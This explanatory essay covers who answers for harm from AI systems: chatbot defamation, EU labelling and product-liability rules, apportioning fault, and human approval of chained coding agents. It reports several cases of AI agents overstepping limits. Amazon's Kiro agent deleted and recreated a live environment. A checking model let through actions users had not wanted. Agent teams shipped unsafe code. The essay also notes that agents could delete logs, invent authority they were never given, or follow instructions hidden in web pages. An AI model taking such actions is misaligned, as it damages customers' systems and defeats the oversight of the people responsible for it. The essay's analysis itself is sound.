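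Starbuck dropped a similar case against Meta, so the court did not rule on these questions. In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI Overview wrongly reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Unlike Walters, the company says it lost customers as a result.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company from liability for text that its own system generated. The law bars treating an online service or user as the publisher of information provided by "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible even "in part" for creating or developing the information. A chatbot's developer is at least partly responsible for creating an accusation that appears nowhere else. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue that the law offers no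 protection for AI-generated content. The argument for immunity is stronger when a system quotes a third party's post word for word, because someone else provided the words.

Section 230 also protects users, so the news firm might argue that its drafts came from "another" provider, the developer. That argument would be hard to defend because the firm wrote the instructions, supplied the documents and trained the scorer, which made it also partly responsible for the accusation.

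### When European publishers must label AI text

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, a deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used to generate or alter it. The deployer doesn't have to label the text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company that accepts responsibility for everything on its website but lets its system post without review still has to label the posts. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

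The Act does not define how thorough the review has to be. Under an early draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, publishers who rely on the exemption would record who holds editorial responsibility, when the review took place, which version the reviewer approved, and what staff and procedures the publisher uses. These records would help the accountant find out whom to ask about the item, but would not show whether the reviewer opened the source documents.

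This lets publishers comply cheaply by having editors skim each item. If a proper ten-minute check costs $10, checking 200 items a day costs $2,000. Spending ten seconds on each costs about $33, and the records look the same. Publishers also have a reason to avoid the label, since readers may think less of an item once they know AI wrote it, as they did of Robin's blog post.

However, a publisher that claims the exemption tells regulators that it reviewed the text and holds editorial responsibility, so it can hardly argue in court that nobody chose the text. In a negligence case, a log showing that the publisher approved the text in ten seconds would be good evidence for the accountant. The risk of a lawsuit should deter publishers from carelessly approving accusations against real people. It does much less to prevent errors that harm no one in particular, such as a wrong election date.

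Ye proposes a better measure of review than time or signatures. News organisations would identify the judgments that somebody must take responsibility for, such as the factual framing, the interpretation of sources and the risk of publishing. For each, a person must be able to explain the judgment, endorse it, defend it if challenged and correct it if it is wrong. Under that test, an editor could let AI suggest headlines with little formality, but could not adopt its claim that the accountant stole money without knowing what the claim was based on. An inspector could pick ten published items and ask the named editor about the most damaging sentence in each.

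### The summer reading list of invented books

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a 64-page summer supplement in its Sunday paper. One page recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The list credited those ten to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also ran the supplement.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had compiled the list for King Features, a Hearst-owned syndicator that sells ready-made content to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the results, and he made no excuses. He was best placed to prevent the error, because only he knew that the list needed checking and searching for 15 titles takes perhaps 15 minutes.

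King Features said he had broken its strict policy against using AI to create content, and it stopped working with him. The policy supports the company's claim that it was deceived, but an editor still should have looked up the books. King Features was selling finished pages to newspapers, and checking them once would have protected every buyer. It therefore deserves a good share of the blame, even though it didn't know he had used AI.

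The *Sun-Times* first said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. This explained what had happened but did not excuse it, because readers had received the pages under the paper's name. The paper had chosen the supplement as a whole but had not chosen any of the individual pieces in it. About a fifth of its staff had taken buyouts two months earlier, which helps explain why it was buying such pages and why nobody read them closely. Its owner later accepted that the paper was responsible for what it printed, did not charge subscribers for the edition, and promised to hold outside content to its own standards.

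Nobody had an obvious claim for defamation, because being credited with a pleasant novel is unlikely to hurt anyone's reputation. If the supplement had called the accountant a thief, the newspaper, the syndicator and the freelancer could all have been sued, but the newspaper would have had the best chance of avoiding liability. Many American states accept a *wire-service defence*, under which a paper is not negligent if it reprints a story from a reputable agency and had no reason to doubt it. The defence makes sense when the agency checks the story, but here the newspaper relied on the syndicator, which relied on the freelancer, who relied on a chatbot.

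Article 50(4) would not have clearly applied to this case either. A list of beach reading may not concern a matter of public interest. The duty to label also falls on whoever uses the AI system, which was the freelancer and perhaps King Features, but not a newspaper that didn't know AI was involved. If the newspaper had used AI itself, it would not have qualified for the exemption, because it had said in its first statement that nobody in the newsroom had approved the pages.

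## Approving the work of chained AI agents

Each buyer of the summer reading list trusted the seller to have checked it. A scaffold can link AI agents in a similar chain, and the person who approves the result may be the only human in it.

### From request to approval

Suppose the search page on the news firm's website is slow, and an engineer asks a team of coding agents to fix it.

1. A planning agent reads the request and the existing code, then splits the work into eight tasks.
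2. For each task, four coding agents write alternative versions.
3. Automated tests eliminate the versions that fail, and a reviewing model picks one of the rest.
4. Another agent joins the eight winners together and writes a summary.
5. The engineer reads the summary, sees that every test passed and clicks "approve".

With four versions of each of eight parts, there were 4^8, or 65,536, possible programs, and the engineer sees only one. They can read its code, but they can't compare it with the rejected versions unless the system keeps them, and they may not know what the tests left out. If no test checks that the search page hides unpublished stories, a version that exposes them could be selected because it is fast. If an agent also wrote the tests, a single misunderstanding of the request could affect both the code and the tests meant to catch it.

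In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes checking as shifting from the person towards evidence the agent can produce, such as passed tests and screenshots. This evidence is useful, but the approver needs to know who decided what to test.

The same thing happens when agents investigate instead of writing code. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), an engineer at Amazon describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. In under 14 minutes, an agent had ruled out the competing explanations and written a diagnosis with a recommended next step. The engineer on call read it and replied with one sentence. Almost 97% of the agent's actions only read data, so it had little opportunity to break anything. But if it had wrongly ruled out the true cause, the engineer would have had to reconsider an explanation that the diagnosis presented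 as already rejected.

Some chains are far longer. Goldberg (2026) reports in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that thousands of agents wrote all the code for AWS Emulator, a program that imitates Amazon's cloud services on a developer's own computer. Nobody could sensibly approve every handoff in a project of that size.

### Ten steps at 98%

If each step in a ten-step chain is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all ten steps will be right about 82% of the time (0.98^10). So almost one result in five will contain an error, even though each agent looks very reliable.

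If a person at the end catches half of the faulty results and has them fixed, the share of sound results rises to about 91%. Without that person, the firm could reach about 90% by cutting the chain to five steps or by making each step 99% reliable. The approver controls only the final check, while the firm decides how long the chain is and which agents to use.

With 50 steps, only 36% of results are sound before the check and 68% after it. An approver who was good enough for the short chain would pass a faulty result about one time in three while being just as careful.

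Real errors are rarely independent. If the planning agent misreads the request, the other agents may all do good work on the wrong problem. In the extreme case, 2% of jobs go wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly, so 98% of results are sound. But a reviewing model that misreads the request in the same way as the planner would probably approve the faulty ones. The calculation also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, though good tests often make such repairs possible.

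### How often people approve

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful person would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in a thousand were dangerous.

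Better evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. If the engineer in the ten-step example caught faults at the overall rate of 13.6%, the final check would raise the share of sound results only from 82% to 84%.

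The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so people protecting a real database might do better. Anthropic also published the results to support a change to its product. Still, the decline over a session fits older research on automation bias, and a quarter of interactive sessions now start with approval requests switched off.

People are much more critical of plans than of commands. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is written in ordinary language and the user knows what they wanted. Users also see it before the agent has done the work, when it is still easy to change course. A deployer that wants human approval to matter should therefore ask for it at the planning stage and before irreversible actions, and less often in between.

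Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

In August 2026, Anthropic began handing most of these approvals to a second model, which blocks actions it considers dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands planted in the tester study, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in another test it let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

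In this design, the checking model doesn't see the agent's own explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. The engineer approving work at the news firm, by contrast, sees a summary written by an agent and often little else.

When a lead agent gives a task to another agent, its instruction appears where the user's request would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised even if no person asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the lead agent delegates the task, while it is still clear that an agent chose it.

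Someone who leaves automatic approval on has chosen to run the agent but has not approved each thing it does. The developer has taken over approving those actions and sets how cautious the checking model is, so the developer should answer for that setting. But Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so an engineer who ignored that advice and lost a customer database would be hard to excuse.

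### Code review when output doubles

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

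The company's number of changes tripled, but its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold, a larger increase than the percentages alone show. Human reviewers remained active, and the number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two thirds.

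An approval without a comment is recorded the same way whether the reviewer found nothing wrong or didn't look. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while their approvals without comments roughly doubled, which suggests that attention did not keep up with the workload.

The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, and developers chose when to start using it.

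Whether a change gets human review may depend less on whether AI wrote it than on the volume of changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result for public AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI and typically somewhat fewer of those made with it, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. For people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

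A manager who doubles the output target without adding reviewers can foresee that reviewers will check less carefully. He et al. recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A named person would be responsible for that decision, which tired reviewers now often make by clicking "approve" without checking the change.

### Teams in which nobody takes charge

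People in groups often leave a problem for someone else, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but the data made it impossible to do both.

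In the basic team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message each other. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two.

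Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and fix the problem if they did. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap. Each agent could complete its own part correctly while nobody checked whether the whole program was safe.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, led to an average increase of about 26 percentage points in the share of cases caught, but the effect varied across models. Adding a written safety specification raised the total gain to about 32 points, and only the combination of a safety lead and a specification worked reliably.

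The results were weaker on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview's team did only three points worse than the single agent on this task, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for just one model. All the models came from one company. The safer programs also cost more to run, so the lead partly changed how the team traded money against missed cases.

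Calling an agent the "lead" gives it a task that would otherwise belong to nobody and the power to carry it out, but doesn't make it a fit target of blame. A person who designs a scaffold without assigning that task has made a design mistake, and published evidence now shows what tends to follow. For the same reason, a firm should be wary of assuming that five human approvers make a change five times as safe as one would.

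### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working properly after Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, made a change. The Financial Times first reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report and Amazon's reply.

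| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A 13-hour interruption to a system that customers used | A brief, "extremely limited" event affecting one cost-tracking service in one region |
| Who let Kiro act | Engineers, who allowed it to make changes | An engineer with "broader permissions than expected" |
| Who approved the deletion | Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, and no second person had to agree | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
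| Cause | An agent working without intervention | A user's error in access controls, "not AI" |

In both accounts, someone at Amazon gave Kiro enough access to a live system to delete part of it. Neither account establishes whether the engineer approved a request to delete the environment or had set Kiro to act without asking. That missing fact matters most for judging the engineer. Approving a clear deletion request would be a serious lapse, worse than approving a vague task and being surprised by the method.

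Kiro's choice of method caused the deletion, though a misconfigured role gave it the permission to do so. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same role could have caused trouble with any tool, or with none. But an engineer with the same permissions might well have chosen a less destructive fix.

"User error" is also an odd description here, because Amazon built and deployed the tool and employed the user. Even if the engineer made the mistake, the company had set up a system in which one person's mistake was enough to let the change through. The Financial Times reported that such a change normally needed a second person's approval, but the AI tools had the same permissions as the people running them.

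Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that this fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. The change does suggest that a precaution was available, but a company can improve its safeguards without having been negligent before. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

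The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false.

A dispute over Amazon's shopping site followed in March. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the phrase before the meeting the document was for. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer could have checked the advice, but might have had no reason to suspect the wiki unless the agent had shown its source and the page's age.

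### When the submitter has to answer for the code

Open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from outsiders, face this problem but cannot train or discipline most contributors. The guidance for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, allows AI assistants but makes the human who submits the code fully responsible for it. That person must review all of the code and ensure that its licence is compatible with the kernel's. A line beginning "Assisted-by" names the AI tool.

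The kernel project also requires a "Signed-off-by" line on each change, which AI agents may not add. A person who signs off certifies that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Each maintainer who passes the change along adds another such line, so every accepted change carries the names of the people who handled it. A scaffold usually has no comparable series of human sign-offs between the first request and the final approval.

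LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programs, requires contributors to read AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it. This rightly puts the work of checking on the contributor first, because an agent can write a thousand lines in a minute, while a volunteer may need an evening to review them. Gentoo, which distributes a version of Linux, went further in 2024 and banned AI-generated contributions, though a ban is hard to enforce when people can hide how they wrote something.

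Being "fully responsible" for kernel code doesn't normally mean promising to pay if a bug crashes someone's server, because the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. Submitters have to explain the code, fix it or lose the maintainers' trust. The certificate of origin is more of a problem, because a contributor can review whether AI-written code works but can't easily tell whether the model copied it from a program with an incompatible licence.

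### Does an agent's act count as its deployer's?

Under a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract for the people using them even if nobody reviewed the terms. If a news firm's AI purchasing agent orders 500 keyboards, the firm generally can't cancel just because no human saw the order.

The argument for extending this to harm is that the deployer chose to act through the agent, benefits from its work and controls its permissions. A deployer that could disown the results would have a reason to replace careful employees with unsupervised software. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, add that calling an agent "autonomous" hides human decisions. When an agent deletes a live system, it does so after people have designed its training, set its permissions and authorised its use.

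In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650. It found that the airline itself had failed to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate, and did not treat the chatbot as a careless employee.

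That difference matters because the law of agency fits software badly. Under the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense. Since software can't commit a legal wrong, anyone who compares it to an employee has to explain what would count as its negligence. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts judge AI systems by objective standards of behaviour and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A court would then ask whether deleting the database would have been careless if a person had done it. That test would be workable, but it isn't settled law.

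Knowledge is even harder to attribute. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on the trading platform. The validity of the trades depended partly on whether the side that profited knew of the mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and upheld the trades. That approach works for a program whose author wrote every rule, but nobody writes the rules that lead a language model to delete an environment.

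Deployers can also object that some acts shouldn't count as theirs. An employer is usually not liable for what an employee does purely for the employee's own ends, and a deployer can argue that the same should hold when an attacker hides instructions in a web page that make an agent act against the deployer's interests. The objection has some force if the deployer used good protection and the attack was new, but little if the deployer let an agent with access to customers' data read any page on the internet.

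Another objection is the problem of many hands, since the developer trained the model, another company may have built the scaffold, and the deployer set the permissions. Medsker and Virmani themselves give this as a reason why it is hard to assign fault in the ordinary way. It is a good argument against holding the deployer solely responsible. But it is a weak argument against letting the injured person claim first against the deployer, usually the only company they dealt with, because the companies can divide the liability among themselves separately.

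A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. For now, this is a better rule than treating software as an employee, because it rules out blaming the AI's autonomy and leaves the court to examine the permissions, tests and checks that people chose.

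### Records that lead back to a person

To examine those choices, a court or an employer needs more than the name of whoever clicked "approve".

| Question after a failure | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What did a person ask for? | The original request, unedited |
| Who gave the agent its powers? | Each permission, with the name of the person who granted it and an end date |
| Which agent added something nobody asked for? | Every instruction that one agent gave another |
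| What did the system reject? | The losing candidates, with their scores and test results |
| What did the approver know? | The exact summary and warnings shown, and which files the approver opened |
| What did the agent do? | Every command, under the agent's own identity |

The last row is easy to get wrong because, if an agent works through an engineer's account, the log may show that the engineer deleted the database when the agent did. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) recommends giving each agent a separate identity, only the permissions it needs, and an explicit record of who delegated the work. It cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from that of AI agents.

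The scaffold should write these records automatically. An agent's own account of its work is useful evidence of what the approver read, but a poor substitute for a log of what the agent did. The firm should also protect the log from the agents, since an agent with broad enough permissions could delete it.

Records of delegation matter because an AI agent in a long chain may act on authority that no person gave. In ordinary agency law, an agent can't create authority simply by claiming to have it. A good log lets an investigator apply the same principle to software. If the fourth agent deleted a customer's files because the third told it to, the investigator can trace the instructions back to the original request and see whether any person asked for a deletion.

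Even a complete log can't show whether the approver understood the change, and Ye warns that detailed records can turn into surveillance. Workers who expect a log to be used against them may switch to private tools that keep no logs. The firm could reduce that risk by logging everything the agents do but recording people only when they grant a permission or approve a change. For risky changes, it could also ask the approver to write a sentence about what might go wrong. An engineer who writes "this could expose unpublished stories" has at least considered the danger, and the next person to review the change knows what to test.

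## Dividing a loss between user, deployer and developer

Good records may show that several companies contributed to a harm, but a court still has to decide which of them are liable and how much each must pay. Suppose the news firm had bought its drafting and scoring tool from a supplier instead of building it, and the supplier had built the tool on another company's language model. The tool ranked a draft containing the false accusation highest, the editor approved it unread, and the accountant lost $100,000 in income.

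### Whether each fault made a difference

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's fault. For a supplier, this means asking what would have happened if the newsroom had used a properly tested tool, not if it had used no tool.

Nobody can rerun that day, so we can only estimate the probability that a neutral scorer would also have put a false draft first. If the worst scorer was in use, which puts a false draft first 27.6% of the time, that probability is only about 7% (2 divided by 27.6). American and English civil courts ask whether something is more likely than not, so the accountant would easily meet that standard.

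The scorer that merely favoured lively copy raised the risk from 2% to about 5%. The increase accounts for about three in five false items, which is more than half and so still enough. If the scorer had raised the risk only to 3%, the share would be one in three, and the accountant would need other evidence, such as the scores of the rejected drafts. Some courts reason the same way about toxic chemicals, asking whether exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease.

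The but-for test fails when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm. If a faulty model and a faulty source document would each have put the accusation into every draft, each company could say that its own fault changed nothing. Courts generally treat both faults as causes in such cases, and the NESS test gives the same result.

### When a human choice breaks the chain

The supplier's best argument is that the editor made the final decision. A later act can relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but usually not if the earlier conduct was dangerous because someone might act that way. In a New York case decided in 1980, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medication had a seizure, crashed into a roadworks site and splashed a worker with boiling enamel. The contractor, which had not put up a proper barrier, blamed the driver. The state's highest court upheld the worker's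 award because the purpose of a barrier was to keep cars out of the site.

A news editor who approves a draft without reading it is like that car. Automation bias makes this lapse foreseeable, especially to a supplier that markets its tool as a way to publish 200 items a day.

The supplier has a stronger argument against bearing the loss if it could reasonably expect a real check. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 case about a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, Lord Atkin based the manufacturer's duty partly on there being "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination", since nobody could see into the opaque bottle before the customer drank from it. An editor with an hour and the source documents can carry out such an examination, but one with a minute and no sources can barely do so.

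Responsibility depends more on what each party knew than on whether it was the user, deployer or developer. An editor who sees that the source document clears the accountant but publishes the accusation anyway has probably broken the chain of causation. So has a firm that received a specific warning about the scorer and a free fix but acted on neither. Under a similar American rule, a drug maker generally meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. But the warning must be adequate. An editor warned only that "outputs may contain errors" would not learn that this tool ranks accusations first.

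### Fault by percentages

Courts have less need to decide whether the chain of causation broke when a jury can divide the fault. The clearest example is a crash in Florida in April 2019. A driver had Tesla's Autopilot switched on and was reaching for his phone when his car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so Tesla did not have to cover the driver's 67%, about $86 million.

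The jury thus treated the driver's lapse as the main cause but still held Tesla partly responsible. It also added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, so the company would pay almost three quarters of the total despite bearing a third of the fault. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that such awards discourage useful innovation.

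Most American states also reduce an award by the injured person's own share of fault. The accountant did nothing to prompt the accusation, so the award is not reduced.

Courts set each party's percentage of the loss without a formula, looking mainly at how blameworthy its conduct was and how strongly it contributed to the harm. This is hard when the harm comes from a combination of parts. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a program that reads CVs without bias on its own but contributes to discrimination once an employer connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. They argue that even if every company cooperated, none could see enough to audit the whole system.

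### Who pays when the developer cannot

Suppose, for illustration, that a court finds the publisher 50% at fault, the supplier of the drafting and scoring tool 30% and the model developer 20%. This assumes that the accountant has won against all three. The claims against the supplier and the developer would be hard to win, because both would argue that they sent a draft to a customer who was free to reject it.

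Under *several-only* liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under *joint and several* liability, the accountant can collect the whole $100,000 from any one defendant, who can then claim *contribution* from the others. The two rules give very different results if the developer has gone bankrupt. For joint and several liability, the table shows what happens if the accountant collects from the publisher.

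| | Several-only | Joint, and the payer bears the missing share | Joint, and the solvent parties split the missing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher (50%) | $50,000 | $70,000 | $62,500 |
| Tool supplier (30%) | $30,000 | $30,000 | $37,500 |
| Model developer (20%) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Loss left with the accountant | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, the publisher and the supplier divide the developer's $20,000 in the ratio 50 to 30. That seems the fairest of the three results. In the middle column, the result depends on whom the accountant pursues. If she collects from the supplier instead, the supplier recovers $50,000 from the publisher and bears the other $50,000, although it was less at fault than the publisher and did nothing to cause the bankruptcy.

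The strongest objection to joint liability is that a defendant with a small share of the fault may have to pay for the whole loss because it has the money. If the publisher also became insolvent, the supplier would pay the full $100,000 for 30% of the fault. But under several-only liability, the accountant would then get only $30,000 for a loss she did nothing to cause, which is worse. English law makes defendants jointly liable for the same damage. Many American states have compromised. In Texas, for example, a defendant generally has to cover the others' shares only if its own is more than 50%, so this publisher, at exactly 50%, would not have to.

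### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), relies much less on fault. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning products that are less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Software counts as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside any business activity, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the software's defects.

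The rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. A correction in May changed the date from December 9. The rules also cover an older AI system if an update or continued learning later changes it substantially, because that makes it a new product.

A third party's contribution to the harm, such as a human approving the output, does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. If defective software recommends a fatal dose and a hurried doctor approves it, the developer owes the family the full amount and can pursue the hospital separately under national law. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone the injured person is responsible for, can reduce what the developer owes.

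The developer can still argue that the software was not defective, since it offered one opinion to a trained professional. The preamble to the European Union's directive makes that argument harder, because it states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe and that manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A doctor's tendency to accept a fluent recommendation looks very similar to that kind of lapse.

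#### Evidence and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but now has more help doing so. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form outsiders can understand, while protecting trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

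A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Disclosure helps a claimant only if the company kept the relevant records. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written with Ana Jankov, points out that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped a result. Those details may be spread across several suppliers. If the law required the missing logs, their absence is itself grounds for presuming a defect. If it did not, a company that kept few records may have little to disclose, and the claimant has to rely on the presumption for difficult cases.

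#### The harms it leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies from a dose that defective software recommended | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money or they are lost for good |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer database | No |
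| The accountant loses clients over the accusation | No |
| A biased ranking costs an applicant a job | No |
| Police jail a man after a false face match | Not for the lost liberty itself |

So the directive would do little for most of the people in the preceding disputes, who lost money, reputation, work or freedom. They have to use other laws, which the directive leaves in place. The accountant might have a claim if the accusation caused a medically recognised depression, but she would still face the obstacle that information does not count as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the CJEU rejected a claim by a reader who followed a newspaper's mistaken tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the reader could argue that the software had malfunctioned, but no court has settled whether that argument works.

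Deployers can also count as manufacturers, for example if they sell a tool under their own name or substantially modify someone else's. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, is surely right that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer merely by using it. The same may not be true of a business that builds its own software, because the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital that trains its own diagnostic model could therefore count as a manufacturer as well as a user.

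#### How far member states have got

Member states have to turn the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on October 27. Januschewsky reported on December 4 that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

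Delay in implementing a directive matters because a person generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Judges must read existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot always interpret a 1980s statute to cover software.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Finland does not allow that defence. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish drafts may also make the presumption for difficult cases easier for claimants to use.

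#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, could have covered some losses that the product rules exclude. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's fault in using or supplying AI, partly by letting courts presume that the fault had led to the harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The comparison understates the product rules, which will already treat AI much like a charger when it injures someone. The gap is in other kinds of harm, and perhaps in harm that a system does before its release. Van Sparrentak wants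 a new law to cover testing and development, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also describes a debate about accidents during testing.

The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act mostly leads to fines and orders, and it gives the accountant no right to compensation.

### What contracts and insurance move

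Contracts cannot take away the accountant's rights, but they can change who finally bears the loss. AI developers commonly make their customers responsible for reviewing outputs. For instance, OpenAI's terms have required users to check outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing them. A publisher that ignored such a term would have trouble passing the loss back to the developer. The same term could help the accountant, since it is evidence that the developer expected false outputs.

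Other terms leave the entire loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes its customers bear losses caused by their own AI agents. The new directive would not help them, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's liability. Suppose the publisher had promised to indemnify the supplier for claims over anything the publisher published. The publisher would then have to cover the supplier's $30,000 as well as the bankrupt developer's $20,000, so it would pay the full $100,000 despite bearing only half of the fault. Under the new directive, companies can still make such arrangements among themselves, but none of them can limit what it owes an injured person.

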